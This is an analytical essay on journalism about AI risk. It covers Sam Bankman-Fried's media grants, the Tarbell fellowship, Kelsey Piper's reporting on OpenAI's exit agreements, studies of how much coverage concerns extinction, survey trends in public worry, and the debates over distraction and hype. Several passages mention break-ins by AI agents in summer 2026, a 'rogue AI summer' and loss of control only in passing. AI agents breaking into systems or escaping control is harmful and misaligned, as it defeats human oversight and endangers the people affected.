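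Before FTX collapsed, Sam Bankman-Fried also funded journalism. His family foundation promised ProPublica $5 million and gave The Intercept a grant, both for reporting on pandemics and how to prevent them, another effective altruist priority. It also awarded Future Perfect a grant for a reporting project planned for 2023, and he invested in Semafor. Much of this money steered newsrooms towards a subject without requiring particular conclusions, and the Tarbell Center's money now works the same way.

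On 16 November 2022, five days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, Piper published Twitter messages in which Bankman-Fried told her that regulators "make everything worse". When she asked whether his talk about ethics was mostly a front, he agreed that a lot of it was. He later said he had thought he was writing to a friend. Vox disclosed the foundation's grant in the article and paused the project the grant was for. At his trial almost a year later, prosecutors asked him about his remarks on regulators.

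Defenders of donor-funded journalism can fairly point out that a writer at a news section Bankman-Fried had funded published some of the most damaging things he ever said. But by then he had no money left to give, and editors across the country wanted to interview him. Coverage from before the collapse would be a better test of whether his grants bought him favorable treatment, but that test is hard to run because outlets he hadn't funded also treated him favorably. In the summer of 2022, Fortune put him on its cover and asked whether he was the next Warren Buffett.

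Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, also secretly lent $43 million to the chief executive of The Block, a cryptocurrency news site. This was much worse than his grants, because neither readers nor the site's journalists knew about the conflict of interest, so they couldn't allow for it. The Tarbell Center publishes a list of its donors, which at least gives readers and reporters a chance to allow for any conflicts.

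### How to test for bias

A proper test would compare fellows' articles with articles about AI by other reporters in the same newsrooms over the same months. Researchers would remove the bylines and any disclosures, then have people who don't know the study's purpose record each article's subject and tone, whether the company concerned had a chance to reply, and how many of the people quoted work for organisations with the same donors as the Center. The researchers would also count factual corrections.

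The number of fellows limits what such a study could detect. Sixteen fellows who each write 30 articles produce 480. Suppose that 20 percent of their colleagues' articles quote someone from an organisation with the same donors. With 480 independent articles in each group, researchers would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a rate of 28 percent among the fellows, at the usual 5 percent significance level. But articles by one writer resemble each other. If the correlation between them is 0.1, the effective sample is

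$$\frac{480}{1 + (30 - 1) \times 0.1} \approx 123$$

With the same clustering in both groups, the fellows' rate would have to be about 36 percent for the researchers to have the same chance. One class of fellows could therefore reveal a large slant but not a slight one, so combining several classes would be better.

If the groups differed, researchers could look for the reason by comparing each fellow's articles with what she wrote before the fellowship. If she was already as critical of AI companies, the Center selected a critic. If she became more critical afterwards, the training or the funding may have changed her. Or she might have learned more about the companies, so researchers would also need to look at corrections to her articles.

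Even if researchers found no difference, they would not have measured the effect of having an extra AI reporter. To do that, they could compare newsrooms that received a fellow with similar ones that met the finalists but didn't get one, counting the AI stories each published before and after the placements. They should take the articles from the newsrooms' own archives, because the Tarbell Center presumably chose the stories it liked best for its website.

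## Has this journalism changed what the press and the public attend to?

Kelsey Piper's reporting for Vox led OpenAI to drop exit agreements that had kept former employees from criticising it. That is good evidence that journalism inspired by effective altruism can change what a company does. This journalism's effect on other newsrooms and on public opinion is much harder to establish. The press now writes more about AI's dangers, and more Americans name AI as an extinction risk, but the release of ChatGPT, public warnings from scientists and the incidents of 2026 could explain both.

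### The OpenAI exit agreements

Several senior employees left OpenAI in the spring of 2024, and hardly any explained why. On Friday 17 May, Piper reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Staff who signed could not admit that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Piper thought this was likely to be worth millions of dollars. The programmer Simon Willison copied the main passage of the report to his blog.

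The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop" and said he had not known about the threat. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the clause dated from 2019 and that the company had noticed it about a month earlier.

Piper's second story, on 22 May, made it harder to believe that the executives had not known. Vox had obtained hundreds of pages of documents, including a letter signed by Kwon that said departing staff had to give up any legal claims against OpenAI within 60 days to keep their equity. In two cases the exit papers expired after seven days. Business Insider reported that Altman's signature was on the incorporation documents, dated 10 April 2023, of the company that handled the equity.

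OpenAI said it would not take vested equity from people who had refused to sign its exit papers. It also removed the ban on criticism from the standard version of those papers and released most former employees from the ban.

Rival outlets seem not to have had the documents, since Business Insider and Gizmodo credited them to Vox. Another reporter might have found the story later, because at least one former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign and was free to talk. OpenAI might also have removed the clause quietly, if Kwon's account is right. But it had announced no change in the month since it noticed the clause, and it acted within days of Piper's first story. So her reporting probably sped up the change and may have made it go further.

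The Tarbell fellow's NBC story about OpenAI's subpoenas is harder to credit with a similar result. OpenAI defended the subpoenas, and the documented change was that NBC added a note about the reporter's funding.

### How much of the news is about extinction?

Extinction takes up a small part of the news about AI. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) analyses 16,312 articles that reported a harm or risk from AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used a language model to sort the risks and kept the six categories it recognised reasonably well. An article could count in several categories.

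| Kind of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, including job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, including privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, including over-reliance and mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety, including child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential, including loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

These shares exclude articles that reported no harm. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) found that 12,385 of 31,252 articles from six countries, or 40 percent, reported negative effects of AI. If the same proportion held across the 27 countries, about 3 percent of all articles on AI would have mentioned existential risk.

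Allaham and colleagues put 20 percent of their American articles under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", a category broader than the effective altruist worry it resembles. In left-leaning outlets, these articles tended to be about unreliable systems, such as chatbots with weak safeguards. Right-leaning outlets concentrated on AI that might annihilate humankind or escape control.

In the 27-country sample, too, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones, in 9.1 percent of articles compared with 6.8 percent. This is slight evidence against the idea that effective altruist journalism drives the coverage, because Vox and most of the newsrooms known to have taken Tarbell fellows are not right-leaning. Right-leaning outlets may have got the subject from Elon Musk or from the news.

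### Did coverage change because of this journalism?

The press was writing about AI risk before the Tarbell Fellowship existed. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) reports that the share of Wall Street Journal articles about AI risk of any kind was low before 2016, and that the subject has been prominent since. A University of Nottingham blog counted more than 2,000 English-language news items on AI and existential risk between 2005 and 2023. Its text says the increase began in about 2017, but the description of its graph says it began after 2018. The blog therefore can't show whether the increase began before Future Perfect, which started in October 2018. Its count also doesn't adjust for the growth of AI news as a whole.

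Press coverage changed again after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares articles from the six months before the release with articles from the six months after, 5,846 in all. The share that described AI in terms of danger rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent, and warning language became up to three times as common. Words such as "risk", "harm" and "safe" counted, so some of these articles may have been about cheating in schools or leaked data.

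*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) used human readers to classify 74 Swedish newspaper opinion pieces about AI published up to October 2023. Thirty-one argued about short-term risks, 11 argued about long-term or existential risks, and 32 made no argument about risk. Both kinds of warning became more common after ChatGPT's release, but short-term warnings increased more. A single mathematician wrote four of the 11 long-term pieces, so one determined writer can noticeably change the debate in a small country.

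Several events in the spring of 2023 make it hard to say what caused the rise. In March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in Time for shutting AI development down. Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and the statement on extinction followed in May. Newspapers would have covered these events without Future Perfect or any Tarbell fellow.

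Some of those events involved people and organisations close to effective altruism, including Yudkowsky and the Future of Life Institute. The movement and its allies may therefore have affected coverage more by taking part in newsworthy events than by paying reporters.

The small number of reporters also limits the direct effect. Allaham and colleagues found 178,172 articles containing AI keywords over 34 months, or about 63,000 a year, after removing press releases and news aggregators. The fellowship had seven fellows in 2024. If each wrote 30 articles a year (an invented figure), together they produced 210, about 0.3 percent of the annual total. Fellows could have had a larger effect only if other reporters followed up on their stories or learned from them. An exclusive can lead to such follow-up coverage, as Piper's did, but most articles don't.

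These content analyses mostly end in 2024, before the Tarbell Center expanded its fellowship and grants. A new analysis would also have to account for the summer of 2026, when the break-ins by AI agents made loss of control a subject that any technology reporter would cover. To isolate the fellows' influence, researchers could count how many other newsrooms took up subjects that a fellow had reported first.

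### Is the public more worried?

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of these risks, has repeatedly asked Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. The question doesn't mention AI, so the answers show what people think of unprompted. Its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives the share who named AI, robots or computers. The table adds confidence intervals calculated from the sample of 300 people.

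| Survey | Named AI | 95% confidence interval | Events shortly before or since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | 4–10% | Release of ChatGPT |
| April 2023 | 12% | 8–16% | Pause letter and Yudkowsky's article in Time |
| April 2024 | 15% | 11–19% | Statement on extinction |
| December 2025 | 24% | 19–29% | *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
| 2026, after the summer | 34% | 29–39% | Break-ins by AI agents |

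The last rise, ten points in less than a year, is unlikely to be due to chance, though the three-point rise between 2023 and 2024 could easily be. But the participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and they may follow technology news more closely than other Americans. The Observatory doesn't consider the 34 percent very meaningful on its own, because some people answered carelessly or contradicted themselves. The trend is more informative, as long as the kind of person who uses Prolific hasn't changed much.

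The Observatory suggests that faster progress in AI, the "rogue AI summer" and media coverage of both caused the latest rise. This explanation includes media coverage in general, but doesn't single out journalism that effective altruists inspired or funded. The film about *AI 2027* had millions of views before the December 2025 survey, but nobody asked respondents whether they had seen it. A follow-up question about where people first heard of the danger would be easy to add and would give a rough idea of such journalism's influence.

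A single news item can make people more worried, at least for a few minutes. In the surveys described in *AI X-risk in the news*, participants rated their concern about existential risk on a scale from 0 to 10, then read or watched one item and rated it again. Average concern rose by 1.3 points after items from CNBC and Time, and by 0.7 after a Fox News video. Because participants answered the same question twice, they may have guessed what the researchers expected and adjusted their answers. The surveys also didn't establish whether the worry lasted.

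Worry may not lead to action either. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who include staff of two organisations that work on AI's risks, argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long. They say this is because people are reluctant to think about death, struggle to imagine exponential growth, and see no connection with their own lives. Their tests suggest that people respond more to messages about jobs, relationships and mental health. A news story about layoffs might therefore do more to increase support for regulating AI than one about human extinction.

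### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics think that attention to extinction is itself harmful. In June 2023, an editorial in the journal Nature, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, argued that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build it, which attracts investment for technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. The editorial also argued that such talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

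Other critics are more concerned with attention. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that people and institutions have limited attention, so a focus on extinction may keep them from dealing with the harm AI does now. The ethicists quoted in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* also blame reporters for inviting predictions of distant disaster.

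Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, object that such critics want to push aside the question of existential risk. They quote the editorial's closing call for "serious discussion about actual risks". The word "actual" presupposes that extinction is not one of these risks, which is the point in dispute. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, reply that society can discuss both kinds of danger. That is possible, but the critics are making a claim about what happens in practice.

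*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the best test so far. The two University of Zurich political scientists ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, and registered their plans in advance so that they could not choose a favourable analysis afterwards. The participants, who came from the United States and Britain according to the Zurich research initiative DIZH, saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, as a source of immediate harm to society or as beneficial. They then reported how concerned they were about different risks.

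Participants who saw the headlines about catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones, whichever headlines they saw.

An experiment of this size could miss only a small distraction effect. If the participants were divided equally among the three experiments and the three kinds of headline, each group had 1,200 people. The smallest difference between two groups that one experiment would detect 80 percent of the time, at the usual 5 percent significance level, is

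$$(1.96 + 0.84) \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{1200}} \approx 0.11 \text{ standard deviations}$$

A fall of that size would move a person with a median level of worry to about the 45th percentile. Combining the three experiments would make even smaller effects detectable. So if reading about extinction makes people worry less about biased or deceptive AI, one set of headlines probably has only a slight effect. The experiments did not measure the effect of years of such headlines.

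The result also concerns only what individuals worry about. People can worry about both kinds of risk at once, but newspapers have limited front-page space, and a reporter who spends a month on one story can't spend it on another. The Swedish opinion pieces give a little evidence against crowding out in the press, because articles on short-term risks increased alongside those on long-term ones. But AI news was growing quickly at the time, and the two subjects might compete more when newsrooms have less space for AI.

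Lawmakers' time is scarcer than news space. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, which is evidence against the distraction argument. But at Britain's AI Safety Summit the following month, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers thought other bodies were better placed to handle bias and misinformation. The summit's focus would have crowded out work on present harms only if those other bodies did less as a result.

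Research funders also have to choose what to support, but donors who care about different harms don't necessarily draw on the same money. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave $1 million over three years to the institute founded by Timnit Gebru, one of the best-known critics of effective altruism. In August 2023, after extinction had become a major news subject, the foundation raised its yearly support with a grant of $1.1 million over two years. One grantee can't represent a whole field, but a general loss of funding would be surprising if leading critics were receiving more.

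### Does the coverage exaggerate the danger?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how the media cover technology, argues in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* that respected newspapers have adopted the scaremongering of the tabloids. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* describes a flood of doomsday stories in the months after ChatGPT's release, including a Time cover with the words "The End of Humanity". It adds that rationalists and effective altruists shape the debate about AI risk and that reporters should make this clear.

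*How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, published by Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, accepts that some outlets exaggerate the risk of extinction, but concludes from several studies that industry leads most coverage of AI and that critical voices don't dominate it. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes research on newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil that found more critical reporting than this suggests. The research also found a recurring assumption, which excited and fearful reporters alike can share, that AI will keep advancing whatever anyone does.

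American newspapers also write negatively about almost everything. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used language models to identify the moral of each of 8,924 articles about AI from North America, China, India and the Middle East. (The first author is Andrew Piper, not Kelsey.) The North American articles were 15 percentage points more likely than the others to convey a lesson about caution. After the researchers adjusted for how negative each article was, the gap fell to five points. This adjustment may remove too much, because even a well-founded warning about AI is negative.

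The comparison with other news is more convincing. An estimated 33 percent of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 41 percent of articles from the same outlets that weren't mainly about it. Editors' preference for bad news explains much of the negative coverage of AI, and they would have that preference regardless of who paid the reporter.

None of this shows that an individual story about extinction is accurate. If only 7 percent of articles about AI's harms mention existential risk, all of them could still exaggerate it, and readers may remember one alarming cover better than a dozen stories about chatbots at work. Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, makes this kind of complaint about a documentary, objecting that it presents Yudkowsky alongside Fei-Fei Li, a pioneering computer scientist, as if their views deserved equal weight.

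She is right that balance can mislead. Yudkowsky thinks that building superintelligent AI with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone, while the median AI researcher in AI Impacts' surveys gave a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. A film that presented his view as typical would exaggerate expert concern, but one that left out the danger would also misrepresent those researchers, since few people would ignore a 5 percent risk of death. Weiss-Blatt (2023) called survey figures on extinction "dubious". Even if the true median were 1 percent, the subject would deserve serious coverage, and a careful reporter would give the figure and say who funded the survey.

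Critics can exaggerate too. El Louadi (2025) writes in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that both *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predict that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. This overstates *AI 2027*, since people survive in one of its two endings.
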